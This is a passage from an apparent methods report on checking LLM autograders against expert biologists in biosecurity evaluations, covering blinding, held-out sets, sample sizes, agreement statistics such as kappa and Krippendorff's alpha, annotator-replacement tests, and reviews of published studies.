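In the expert-graded sample, the autograder caught 72 of the 80 flawed answers, or 90 percent. But each of the 8 it missed, from the first row, stands for ten answers, while each of the 72 it caught, from the second row, stands for only two. Weighted this way, the autograder caught 144 of an estimated 224 flawed answers, so its specificity, the share of expert-failed answers that it also fails, is about 64 percent. Reporting the raw 90 percent after oversampling the answers the autograder failed would overstate its specificity by about 26 percentage points.

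### Hiding the autograder's score

People tend to accept marks that they are shown, so asking experts to correct the autograder's marks can bias the comparison, even though it looks faster than grading from scratch. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers sorted quotations from community discussions into themes, some unaided and others with labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions saved no time, but the workers felt more confident and adopted many of them. The models then looked significantly more accurate when they were scored against labels that people had made with the models' help.

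Even experts are influenced by seeing a model's labels first. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy specialists assigned topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. When they worked unaided, their labels included 44.0 percent of GPT-4's, and GPT-4's included 57.7 percent of theirs. When they saw GPT-4's labels first, these figures were 71.4 and 79.5 percent. They also worked more than twice as fast, which makes this method appealing. The comparison covered only four interviews, and GPT-4's labels may have drawn attention to topics that the specialists would otherwise have missed. But an evaluator can't separate that benefit from deference, so grades that experts give after seeing the AI's grades are not an independent check.

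An expert can also infer the autograder's verdict from how the answers were selected. If experts receive only answers that passed, as in the petunia test, any expert who knows the procedure knows the verdict on every answer. Mixing in failed answers and shuffling them all prevents this. The experts also should not know whether a person or a model wrote an answer, or see one another's grades. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, followed most of this procedure. One expert labelled 320 responses, and a second relabelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the model's.

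### Keeping held-out answers separate

Evaluators usually improve an autograder by studying its mistakes. Suppose an evaluator finds that the autograder overlooked an answer that left out kanamycin, and changes the rubric item to "spreads the cells on agar that contains kanamycin; a mention of resistance elsewhere does not count". The autograder now marks that answer correctly. The change is worth making, but the correct mark only shows that the autograder can follow an instruction written for that answer. It might still miss a different omission, such as skipping the hour of growth before plating.

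Choosing the best of several sets of instructions inflates the result even if nobody writes a rule for a particular answer. For example, ten versions of the grader's instructions might each truly catch 85 percent of flawed answers. If the evaluator tests them all on the same 40 flawed answers and their errors are independent, the best version will catch about 93 percent on average. The extra eight points are luck and would disappear on new answers. Real versions make many of the same errors, so the inflation is usually smaller but doesn't go away.

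The evaluator needs development answers, used to adjust the rubric and instructions, and held-out answers, which nobody consults until the adjustments are finished. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), calls failure to separate them one of the most common and consequential mistakes in tuning an evaluation. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final test, though it says absolute numbers matter more than percentages. Those proportions look wrong for checking an autograder. Of 200 expert-graded answers, 40 to 60 would be held out, and if 10 percent of answers are flawed, the held-out set would contain only four to six flawed answers. The held-out set should probably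 get the larger share, because it has to support the final claim.

How the evaluator splits expert-graded answers between tuning and testing should depend on what the test is for. If a rubric changes after the evaluator has read three answers to a question, a fourth answer to that question shows whether the revised rubric works on new text. To test whether the grader's general instructions work with a rubric they were not tuned on, the evaluator has to hold out whole questions. Pencharz and colleagues report that their autograder's scores correlated strongly with expert grades only after several rounds of changes, and that little of this work carried over to new tasks. A good result on one protocol is therefore weak evidence that the autograder will work on another.

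If the autograder fails the final test and the evaluator studies its errors to fix it, the held-out answers become development answers, and the next test needs new ones. It is sensible to have experts grade a reserve batch at the start, or at least to budget for one.

### How many experts, and what to do when they disagree

Having one expert grade each answer covers the most answers for a given budget, but when the expert and the autograder disagree, there is no way to tell which is wrong. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend using at least three people and 50 to 100 randomly chosen examples. Their test compares how closely the model and one person each match the other people, and repeats this for every person. The model passes if it does well enough in at least half of these comparisons, after an allowance for its lower cost.

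This procedure avoids an unfair comparison. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, three people scored each answer, and the model's scores correlated better with their average than their individual scores did with one another. The likely reason given in the study is that averaging cancels out individual quirks. An average is therefore a steadier target than one expert's scores, which gives an autograder compared with an average an advantage over an expert compared with another expert. Calderon and colleagues compare the model and the excluded person with the same target.

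Averaging can also hide disagreement. Three experts who each award six points out of eight produce an average of six, and so do experts who award eight, eight and two. The expert who awarded two may have noticed that the protocol cannot work, and a majority vote would also overrule that person. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting these evaluations, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that majority voting can suppress legitimate dissent and that a single senior adjudicator has a lot of influence over the result. They illustrate good reporting with an invented evaluation in which graders disagree on 23 percent of questions, discuss each one for 15 minutes, and drop the 7 percent of responses on which they cannot agree.

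Discussion is usually the best of these options, because an expert who spotted a fatal omission can point it out. Dropping disputed answers is riskier, because they may be the ones the autograder is most likely to misgrade, and removing them would make it look more accurate. The evaluator can keep each expert's original grade, record the agreed grade separately, and report the autograder's results with and without the disputed answers.

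Some disputes are about the rubric. When the petunia experts and the autograder disagreed about the unnamed vector, Pencharz and colleagues saw two possible fixes. If experts agree that naming the vector is unnecessary, the requirement can be removed, and if they insist on it, the rubric can state that a generic vector is wrong. Either fix makes that answer a development answer, because it was used to revise the rubric.

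### How many answers are enough

For specificity, the number that counts is the number of flawed answers. If the autograder catches a share *p* of *n* independently sampled flawed answers, the 95 percent margin of error is approximately

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If the autograder catches 85 percent of 40 flawed answers, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 96 percent. It could be missing as many as about a quarter of flawed answers or as few as one in 25. Halving the margin takes four times as many flawed answers.

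A perfect result needs a different calculation, because the formula gives a margin of zero. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of missing none of *n* flawed answers is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this chance equal to 5 percent gives an upper limit for *m* of roughly 3/*n*.

| Flawed answers | Margin at 85% caught | Upper limit on miss rate if none missed | Random answers needed if 10% are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
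| 20 | ±16 points | 15% | 200 |
| 40 | ±11 points | 7.5% | 400 |
| 80 | ±8 points | 4% | 800 |
| 160 | ±6 points | 2% | 1,600 |

For very small samples, 3/*n* overstates the possible error rate, but the exact upper limit is still high. If two experts had upheld all five petunia answers they checked for a task, up to 45 percent of the answers the autograder called feasible could still have been wrong.

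The last column assumes random sampling. Oversampling the autograder's failures finds flawed answers faster, but the same number of flawed answers then gives a less precise estimate of specificity. In the 960-answer example, the experts found 80 flawed answers, which would give a margin of about eight points under random sampling. But the estimate depends heavily on the eight false passes found among the 80 passed answers that experts read. The true share of false passes among all passed answers could be anywhere from about 5 to 19 percent, which puts specificity between roughly 49 and 78 percent. To narrow that range, experts have to read more of the answers that the autograder passed.

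An evaluator who only wants a model's average score needs fewer expert grades. Kim's method takes the average of all the autograder's scores and corrects it by the weighted gap between expert and autograder in the expert-graded subset. Let *n\** be the number of expert grades needed without an autograder, *N* the number of answers the autograder scores, and *R*² the share of variation in expert scores that the autograder's scores predict. Rearranging Kim's equation gives the number of expert grades needed:

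*n* = *n\**(1 − *R*²) / (1 − *R*² × *n\**/*N*)

With *n\** at 200 and *R*² at 0.7, an evaluator with 2,000 autograded answers needs 65 expert grades, and one with 960 needs 71. Adding more autograded answers can't bring the requirement below 60. Kim also finds that experts should grade more answers from groups where the autograder predicts expert grades poorly, though in the cases examined this saved at most 13 percent compared with sampling every group at the same rate. The formula requires an estimate of *R*² from a pilot, and if the pilot overestimates it, the evaluator will collect too few expert grades. The formula also doesn't cover specificity, because a few false passes barely change an average.

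### Small expert pools and restricted text

These margins assume the experts are right, and when flawed answers are rare, even a careful expert can distort the result. Suppose 20 of 200 answers are flawed, and a single expert misjudges 5 percent of the flawed answers and 5 percent of the sound ones. The expert fails 19 of the flawed answers but also nine of the 180 sound ones. An autograder that made no mistakes would agree with only 19 of those 28 failures, so its measured specificity would be 68 percent. Grading more answers would not help, because the expert's mistakes would grow in proportion.

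A second expert helps a great deal if the two make unrelated mistakes. With the same figures, we would expect both experts to fail fewer than one sound answer. In a small field, though, the available experts may share habits, and the people who grade the answers may also have written the rubric. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that they set their feasibility threshold with advice from only a few experts and would prefer the consensus of a larger group. Held-out answers don't reveal shared habits if the same few people grade them. At least one grader should have had no part in writing the rubric.

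Time is also a limit. If one answer in ten is flawed, finding 160 flawed answers by random sampling means reading 1,600. Three experts who each graded all of them at five minutes per answer, the pace of RAND's assistants on BioTAQ, would need 400 hours in total. Answers to tasks like the petunia one would take longer, because they can run to more than 3,000 tokens (word fragments), about ten times the length of an ordinary short answer.

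When text is restricted, there tend to be fewer questions as well as fewer readers, and collecting more answers to the same few questions is a poor substitute for more questions. A model that omits the antibiotic in one answer will often omit it in others, and the autograder will probably grade each omission the same way. If 40 flawed answers come from eight questions, five from each, and the autograder's results within a question have a correlation of 0.5, the 40 answers carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. The margin of error on an 85 percent catch rate then grows from 11 percentage points to about 19.

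Evaluators can save scarce experts' time by developing the grader mostly on harmless protocols, which any qualified biologist may read, and keeping the hazardous answers for the held-out test. If the grader failed that test, some hazardous answers would still have to be used in development. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from regrading the answers. Dev and colleagues caution against treating human grades as a gold standard, but only people with access to BioTAQ's restricted answers and grades can check them for mistakes.

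## Measuring agreement between the model grader and the experts

The same grades can make an autograder look excellent on one statistic and poor on another. Suppose three biologists each mark 200 protocols as pass or fail, where a pass means that the protocol would work. Their majority verdict is the expert reference grade, and the autograder marks the same protocols.

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
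|---|---|---|---|
| Autograder passes | 38 | 24 | 62 |
| Autograder fails | 2 | 136 | 138 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

### Raw agreement and chance

Raw agreement is how often the autograder and the experts give the same verdict. Here they match on 38 + 136 = 174 of 200 protocols, or 87 percent. That is only 7 percentage points above the 80 percent a grader would reach by failing every protocol without reading it, since the experts failed 160 of the 200.

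Cohen's kappa measures how much better than chance the agreement is. If *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

The experts pass 20 percent of the protocols and the autograder passes 31 percent. If both assigned verdicts at random in those proportions, they would both pass 0.20 × 0.31 = 6.2 percent of protocols and both fail 0.80 × 0.69 = 55.2 percent, so *pₑ* is 0.614. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes kappa as the agreement beyond chance divided by the agreement beyond chance that perfectly agreeing graders would achieve. Here that is 0.256 / 0.386, or about 0.66. For the grader that fails everything, *pₒ* and *pₑ* are both 0.80, so kappa is zero.

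The two measures often diverge in real data. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), people who compared chatbot answers agreed 82.7 percent of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was 0.478. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of model graders in medicine, cites a study with 80 percent raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59. The grader that fails everything also has 80 percent raw agreement, so raw agreement alone does not distinguish a moderately good grader from a useless one.

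Kappa compares two graders at a time. Krippendorff's alpha measures chance-corrected agreement among any number of graders, even when some grades are missing, and it works for numerical scores as well as verdicts:

α = 1 − *Dₒ* / *Dₑ*

*Dₒ* is the average disagreement between two grades of the same answer, and *Dₑ* is the average disagreement between two grades drawn at random from the whole pool. In the example, the autograder and the majority differ on 26 of 200 protocols, so *Dₒ* is 0.13. Their 400 verdicts include 102 passes and 298 fails, so two drawn at random would differ 38.1 percent of the time, and *Dₑ* is 0.381. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.13/0.381, again about 0.66. Researchers often want an alpha of at least 0.8 before they rely on a set of labels, and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

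Weighted kappa suits grades that have an order, such as correct, partially correct and incorrect, because it penalizes a near miss less than a complete reversal. In the quadratic version, which *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used for one of its scores, a two-step error counts four times as much as a one-step error.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the pass rate

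Kappa gives false passes and false fails the same weight, so it can't show which error an autograder is more likely to make. Sensitivity and specificity measure the two separately. Sensitivity is the share of protocols passed by the experts that the autograder also passed, here 38 of 40, or 95 percent. Specificity is the share of protocols failed by the experts that the autograder also failed, here 136 of 160, or 85 percent. This autograder is therefore more likely to pass a flawed protocol than to fail a good one.

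Because flawed protocols are four times as common as good ones, those false passes inflate the reported pass rate to 31 percent, when it should be 20 percent. Of the 62 passes, 24 (39 percent) are wrong. A reader who sees only that the autograder agrees with experts 87 percent of the time would probably not guess this.

Measured agreement with the experts changes with the model under test, even if the autograder stays the same. The following table keeps sensitivity at 95 percent and specificity at 85 percent, and varies only the share of protocols that experts pass.

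| Experts pass | Raw agreement | Kappa | Reported pass rate | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 0.71 | 87% | 2% |
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 55% | 14% |
| 20% | 87% | 0.66 | 31% | 39% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 0.34 | 19% | 75% |

Kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.34 even though the autograder grades good and flawed protocols exactly as before. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025), Geijer, Båth and Wessman describe the same effect in medicine, where kappa can be low for a rare disease even though two doctors nearly always agree. They conclude that kappa values from different studies can be compared only in broad terms. A grader with a kappa of 0.7 on a weak model's answers may therefore be considerably better or worse than one with a kappa of 0.7 on a strong model's answers.

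Gwet's AC1, one proposed remedy, estimates chance agreement differently and stays closer to raw agreement when one verdict dominates. In the 200-protocol example, the autograder scores 0.79, but the grader that fails every protocol scores 0.76, so AC1 is a poor choice here. Geijer and colleagues suggest reporting at least two measures. Publishing the four counts in the first table would be better still, because readers could use them to calculate every statistic discussed so far.

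A higher kappa does not always mean a more accurate pass rate. Suppose another autograder passes 27 of the 40 good protocols and 13 of the 160 flawed ones. It also makes 26 mistakes, so raw agreement is still 87 percent. Its kappa is lower, at 0.59, but it reports the correct pass rate of 20 percent because the 13 false passes cancel the 13 false fails. This autograder would be better for estimating how often a model succeeds but worse for finding the good protocols, since it misses about a third of them.

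### Scores instead of verdicts

When graders give scores, evaluators often report a rank correlation, which measures whether the autograder puts the answers in the same order as the experts. If no scores are tied, Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*dᵢ*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *dᵢ* is the difference between the two ranks of answer *i* and *n* is the number of answers. A value of 1 means an identical order and −1 means the reverse order.

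Suppose the experts also score the protocols from 0 to 10, with a pass mark of 5. The table below shows five of them, with scores from two other invented graders. One always scores two points higher than the experts, and the other is sometimes three points higher and sometimes three points lower.

| | Scores for the five protocols | Rank correlation | Normalized mean absolute error | Signed bias | Alpha |
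|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 | – | – | – | – |
| Generous grader | 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 1.0 | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.68 |
| Erratic grader | 5, 0, 7, 3, 8 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |

The generous grader has a perfect rank correlation with the experts, yet it passes four of the five protocols and the experts pass two. *A Critical Review of Ultra-Short-Term Heart Rate Variability Norms Research* gives a similar example of a heart-rate monitor that always reads 10 beats too high, and warns that many researchers mistake its perfect correlation for agreement.

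Normalized mean absolute error, the measure that Dev and colleagues used on BioTAQ, doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low. Signed bias is the average of autograder score minus expert score, also as a fraction of the scale. High and low errors cancel, so it shows whether the autograder is lenient or harsh overall. The two measures need to be reported together. The erratic grader, for example, has no signed bias, but its scores are off by 2.4 points on average. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the 200 verdicts have a mean absolute error of 0.13 and a signed bias of +0.11, which is the rise in the pass rate from 20 to 31 percent.

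Evaluators can also report how much the errors vary. Medical researchers usually do this with limits of agreement, which are the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the differences. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* found this method in 85 percent of the studies it reviewed. For the generous grader, both limits are +2, so subtracting two points would correct every score. No fixed adjustment would help the erratic grader, whose limits are about −5.9 and +5.9.

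Correlation can also understate agreement. In *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring*, a blood-oxygen sensor correlated poorly with the reference device because the readings hardly varied, even though its average error was only 0.6 percentage points. Similarly, if a strong model's protocols all score 7 or 8, the experts and the autograder might never differ by more than a point, yet rank the protocols quite differently.

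Rank correlations are also hard to interpret when many items tie, as they must if graders score 100 items from 1 to 5 (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, *Beyond correlation*, 2024). With pass-fail verdicts, 160 of the 200 protocols are tied. Rank correlation also needs grades that form a scale. Deng and colleagues did not use it for their five-category grading of school science answers, because labels such as "contradictory" and "irrelevant" have no natural order.

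### The autograder as one more grader

An autograder's kappa of 0.66 with an expert is hard to judge alone, because qualified biologists don't agree perfectly with each other either. The natural comparison is the agreement between experts, calculated with the same statistic on the same answers. If that is 0.65, the autograder is doing about as well as another biologist would, but if it is 0.90, the autograder is doing much worse.

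Several studies of model graders outside biology use this comparison. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), which evaluates automatically written literature surveys, the model grader's average kappa with the human experts was 0.65, and the experts' average with one another was 0.70. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* compared the model grader's kappa with the kappas for all ten pairs of its five experts. It also gave a 95 percent interval for each of the model's kappas, which helps readers avoid overinterpreting small differences. In the 200-protocol example, the interval around 0.66 runs from about 0.55 to 0.78. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) calls a model grader human-like if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average, which was 0.801.

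For a fair comparison, the autograder and each expert must be measured against the same target. Suppose the three biologists were unanimous on 182 of the 200 protocols, and on the other 18, one biologist disagreed with the other two. Each biologist was the one who disagreed six times, twice by failing a protocol that the others passed and four times by passing one that they failed. Any two biologists then agree on 94 percent of protocols, with a kappa of 0.82. Suppose also that the autograder's 26 mistakes were all on unanimous protocols. It then agrees with any single biologist on 84 percent of protocols, with a kappa of 0.59, which is the fair figure to compare with 0.82. The earlier figure of 0.66 was higher because it measured the autograder's agreement with the majority.

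#### The alternative annotator test

The alternative annotator test from Calderon and colleagues uses this idea to decide whether a model can replace human annotators, excluding one expert at a time. For pass-fail verdicts, it works as follows.

1. For each protocol, calculate the share of the remaining experts who gave the same verdict as the autograder, and the share who gave the same verdict as the excluded expert.
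2. Let ρ*ᶠ* be the proportion of protocols on which the autograder's share is at least as high as the expert's, and ρ*ʰ* the proportion on which the expert's is at least as high as the autograder's. Ties count for both.
3. Choose an allowance ε for the autograder's lower cost, and use a *t*-test to check whether ρ*ᶠ* is significantly greater than ρ*ʰ* − ε. If so, the autograder wins against that expert.
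4. Repeat for every expert, and correct for the number of tests. The autograder passes if it wins against at least half of them, which with three experts means two.

In the example, we first leave out the first biologist. On the 26 protocols that the autograder got wrong, this biologist matched both colleagues and the autograder matched neither. The autograder did better on the six where the biologist disagreed with both colleagues. The remaining 168 are ties. So ρ*ᶠ* is 174/200, or 0.87, ρ*ʰ* is 194/200, or 0.97, and the gap is 0.10. Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for experts because expert grades are expensive. The gap is significantly smaller than that, so the autograder wins. The numbers are the same for the other two biologists, so the autograder passes with three wins out of three.

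This verdict is generous to a grader that made 26 clear mistakes, while each biologist disagreed with the majority six times. With an ε of 0.1, it would not have beaten any of the biologists. Calderon and colleagues say that researchers may choose another value if they can justify it, for example by the consequences of annotation mistakes. On their own datasets, nearly every model passed when ε was above 0.3 and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05, so a pass means little unless the report states the value. A wrong verdict in biosecurity can matter far more than an expert's fee, so there is a good case for setting ε below 0.2 and choosing the value before seeing the results.

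A bad grader can also pass the test when most verdicts are the same. The grader that fails everything ties on most protocols, because most protocols deserve to fail. Its gap in the example is 0.15. With 200 protocols it narrowly fails the test after the correction for multiple tests, but with 400 in the same proportions it would pass. Calderon and colleagues found a similar problem in expert ratings of news summaries. The experts gave the top mark for consistency 89 percent of the time, and Mistral-v3, a weak model that also gave mostly top marks, passed on that criterion. Their remedy is to weight each item by the inverse frequency of its majority verdict, so that passes and fails count equally overall. With those weights, the gap for the grader that fails everything rises to about 0.4, well above the allowance.

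Evaluators who have only one qualified biologist can use another version of the procedure, which checks whether the autograder or non-experts match the biologist better. RAND's comparison of GPT-4.1 with research assistants was similar, although three biologists supplied the target scores. An autograder can look good in this comparison simply because the non-experts grade badly, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't fully prevent this.

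#### Swapping the autograder into the panel

The alternative annotator test needs the same experts to grade every item, which is difficult when each has only a few hours. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement, so different biologists can grade different protocols as long as each protocol gets at least three grades. The test draws random samples of the items, takes three human grades for each item, and replaces one with the model's grade. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha (α) for the all-human panel with α for the mixed panel. By default, the model passes if the swap increases the panel's disagreement, measured as 1 − α, by no more than 10 percent, with a margin for sampling error.

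The autograder in the example would fail this test. The three biologists' alpha is 0.82, so the largest acceptable drop is about 0.02, but swapping in the autograder lowers alpha to 0.66. The same grades therefore pass one published test and fail the other when each test is run at its recommended settings. The stricter test seems closer to what an evaluator needs, since the swap nearly doubles the panel's disagreement.

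Omar and colleagues also checked the test in simulations where they knew the right answers. With 100 items, 88 percent of the models that were more accurate than the simulated humans passed, as did fewer than 5 percent of those that were less accurate. With 200 items, 98 percent of the more accurate models passed. The researchers then ran the test on 20 real datasets, none about laboratory protocols. Models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, or 95 when each used its best prompt. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the dataset.

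### Why matching the panel does not prove correctness

Each of these comparisons uses the experts as the standard, so an autograder can score well just because the experts disagree with each other. As an extreme example, suppose two biologists give opposite verdicts on a protocol. An autograder that flips a coin will always agree with one of them, so its average agreement with the two is higher than their agreement with each other.

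Elangovan and colleagues found this pattern in real data. On a test in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, five people labelled each item, with an alpha of 0.70 among them. The alpha between their majority label and that of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet was 0.72, which makes the model look as good as a person. But on the items where all five people agreed, the model's alpha was only 0.83, compared with 1.00 for the people. On the most disputed items, the model's alpha was 0.37 and the people's was 0.04, which raised the model's overall standing relative to the people.

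They recommend reporting results separately for items on which people agreed and items on which they disagreed. In the 200-protocol example, the autograder was wrong on 26 of the 182 protocols about which the biologists were unanimous, or 14 percent. This figure calls for some caution, because selecting unanimous protocols guarantees perfect agreement among the biologists, and a fourth biologist would probably disagree with a few of their verdicts. Even so, mistakes on these protocols are harder to attribute to differences of opinion.

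If the experts hardly agree with each other, comparing the model grader with them becomes meaningless. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random began to pass their test once human alpha fell below 0.1, and they advise using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. That minimum prevents absurd results, but it is very low for deciding whether a protocol would work, a question that usually has a right answer. If biologists' alpha on such a question is 0.3, the rubric or the choice of graders probably needs attention before the autograder does. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to always report agreement among the human graders, and McCaslin and colleagues include it in their reporting standard.

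High agreement among the experts doesn't show that the grades are correct either, because the biologists and the autograder may all overlook the same missing antibiotic. Omar and colleagues state that their test cannot detect such shared errors, and Elangovan and colleagues note that statistics designed for human graders assume mistakes are mostly random. Detecting an error that everyone makes requires evidence from outside the panel, such as the result of running a harmless protocol in the laboratory.

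### Items, answers and models

Agreement also depends on whether the evaluator counts rubric items or whole answers. If the rubric has eight items, the 200 protocols produce 1,600 separate marks. Suppose that a protocol passes only if it has all eight items, and that the autograder's only wrong marks were one in each of the 26 protocols where its verdict was wrong. It then marked 1,574 items correctly, so its agreement is 98.4 percent per item but 87 percent per answer. Reporting only the per-item figure would make the autograder's verdicts look far more reliable than they are.

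A single agreement figure for all items can also hide an item on which the autograder is weak. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three models as graders of chatbot replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Their overall kappas with the human consensus were 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75, but the values for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. If an autograder is weak on the protocol rubric's item about the antibiotic in the plates, good agreement on the other seven items doesn't make up for it. Total scores can hide errors too, because an autograder that wrongly credits the antibiotic and wrongly withholds credit for the heat shock still gives the right total.

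Developers may care less about single answers than about which of several models is more capable. An autograder can get that right even if it is lenient, provided that it is equally lenient with every model. With a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 85 percent, a model whose true pass rate is *p* gets a reported rate of

0.95*p* + 0.15(1 − *p*) = 0.15 + 0.80*p*

A higher true pass rate always gives a higher reported one, so the order of the models is correct, but the reported rates themselves are wrong. A model that never wrote a workable protocol would still get a reported pass rate of 15 percent, and a true difference of 10 percentage points between two models would appear as 8. An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can correct the scores.

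The autograder can rank models in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them. Suppose one model's true pass rate is 20 percent and the autograder catches 85 percent of its flawed protocols, so its reported rate is 31 percent. A second model succeeds 25 percent of the time, but its mistakes are easier to see, so the autograder catches 95 percent of them. With the same sensitivity, its reported rate is 27.5 percent, and the better model ranks second. A correct ranking of a few models is also weak evidence that the autograder works, since a grader that ordered three models at random would be right one time in six. Evaluators comparing models therefore need to check that specificity is about the same for all of them.

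## Agreement found in published biology studies

Few published studies compare a model grader with biologists, and they measured different things. Most of these comparisons come from RAND's two reports and the UK institute's petunia task. Another comes from *From Intention To Implementation* (2024), which tested BioResearcher, an AI system that plans biomedical experiments.

| Study | Answers checked | Experts | Grader | Result |
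|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persaud and colleagues | Answers and protocols on common laboratory techniques | Not stated in RAND's summary | Not stated in RAND's summary | "Parity", with no figure in the summary |
| Dev and colleagues, BioTAQ | 48 answers from Mistral-7B | Three biologists, scores averaged | GPT-4.1 | Average error of 0.120 of the scale |
| Dev and colleagues, TwistDNA | 70 logs from seven models | One of three biologists per log | GPT-4.1 | Average error of 0.038 of the scale |
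| Pencharz and colleagues | A small sample of petunia answers that the autograder had called feasible | Two per answer | Language models, median of ten runs | Experts downgraded more than 70 percent |
| *From Intention To Implementation* | 18 protocols for one research objective | Three | A language model | Experts found 80.4 percent of its assessments accurate |

### RAND's finding of parity

Persaud and colleagues used their autograder to score 11 models. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did best, and models with stronger general reasoning tended to score higher. RAND's summary says that the autograder reached parity with human experts in preliminary checks, but it does not give the statistic behind this claim. Parity might mean that the autograder disagreed with the experts no more than they disagreed with one another, which would be a strong result. It might also mean only that the average scores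 were similar, which can happen even with many grading errors if the scores that are too high offset those that are too low.

The link with reasoning ability is some evidence that the grader is valid, but a grader that rewarded fluent, well-organised answers regardless of content would probably also rank GPT-4 near the top.

Dev and colleagues later reported an error of 0.120 for GPT-4.1 on the same question set, equivalent to between two and three items on the longest BioTAQ rubric, which has 22. Calling that parity would also require knowing how much the biologists' scores differed. The figure applies only to answers from Mistral-7B. If the original parity check used the same 48 answers, the ranking of the 11 models depends on the autograder being about as accurate on GPT-4's answers as on those of a much weaker model.

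Persaud and colleagues list clarity and the order of steps as rubric design problems they still had to address. Order is hard to grade with a rubric that only records whether each item is present. In the transformation example, an answer that heats the cells before adding the plasmid contains both steps, but hardly any DNA would get in. If an autograder and an expert both ticked the two items, they would agree perfectly even though the protocol would fail.

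### The petunia answers

The UK institute's result looks like the opposite of parity. Its autograder judged 86 percent of the petunia answers from OpenAI's o1-preview feasible, and 61 percent of those from the late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts then checked a sample of the answers it had judged feasible and downgraded more than 70 percent of them. Pencharz and colleagues do not say how many fell below the pass mark of 5 out of 10, and some may have lost only a point or two. If all the downgraded answers fell below it, and if the sample was typical of o1-preview, at most about 26 percent of that model's answers would be feasible, instead of 86 percent.

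The sample was too small for a reliable estimate of the error rate. The institute normally checks five answers per task, so "more than 70 percent" may mean four out of five. Still, that result would be very unlikely if the autograder were nearly always right.

Pencharz and colleagues also report a strong correlation with expert grades, but they don't give a coefficient. The correlation is compatible with the preceding result because a uniformly generous grader still puts the answers in the right order.

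The institute's rubric design may have made the leniency worse. Its 0-to-10 scale works like a ladder. Each score requires everything that the lower scores require, and the autograder stops at the first requirement that the answer does not meet. Pencharz and colleagues describe two answers that both score 2 because they lack the same component. With that component, one would have scored 3 and the other 8. Wrongly crediting a single component can therefore add six points, whereas the same mistake adds one point on a rubric that adds up items. The autograder also awards separate partial credits, which are less sensitive to a single mistake, but the institute uses the ladder score to decide whether an answer is feasible.

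The experts' main disagreement with the autograder was over answers that did not name the vector. Because the experts kept closely to the rubric and did not use their own discretion, this was a disagreement about how to read the rubric. Pencharz and colleagues do not settle whether a competent plant biologist could have made the experiment work with a generic vector.

### BioResearcher's protocols

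In the BioResearcher study, GPT-4o wrote 18 protocols for a single research objective, and a language model assessed each one on five dimensions. Three experts then reviewed the model's verdicts and its reasons for them. They judged the model accurate 91.1 percent of the time on completeness and 71.3 to 88.9 percent of the time on the other four dimensions.

With 18 protocols, the margin of error on 71.3 percent is about 21 percentage points, and the 20-point gap between the best and worst dimensions could be chance. The grader may still have been good at checking whether a protocol had all its parts and worse at everything else. The protocols also shared one objective, so these results are little evidence of how the grader would do on another.

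The larger problem is that the experts saw the grader's verdict and argument before giving their own view. People who see a model's labels first tend to adopt them, so independent grading would probably have found less agreement than 80.4 percent. The study also reports that the experts agreed closely with one another, with an average Fleiss' kappa (a chance-corrected measure of agreement among more than two graders) of 0.86. But this kappa measures how far they agreed about whether the model was right after all reading the same explanation, so it does not show that they would have given the protocols the same grades unaided.

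*LabCompiler* (2026), which turns imperfect written protocols into instructions that people and laboratory machines can carry out, used a better design to check its model graders. Eight biologists took part, and two of them independently scored each sampled response with the same rubric as the model graders. They did not know which model had written the response or what score the graders had given it. The sample included 30 percent of the responses on repairing faulty protocols and all 259 cases from iGEM, a synthetic biology competition for students. An evaluator of hazardous protocols would need to do something similar, which is feasible with eight experts.

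### Benchmarks with scores but no agreement figure

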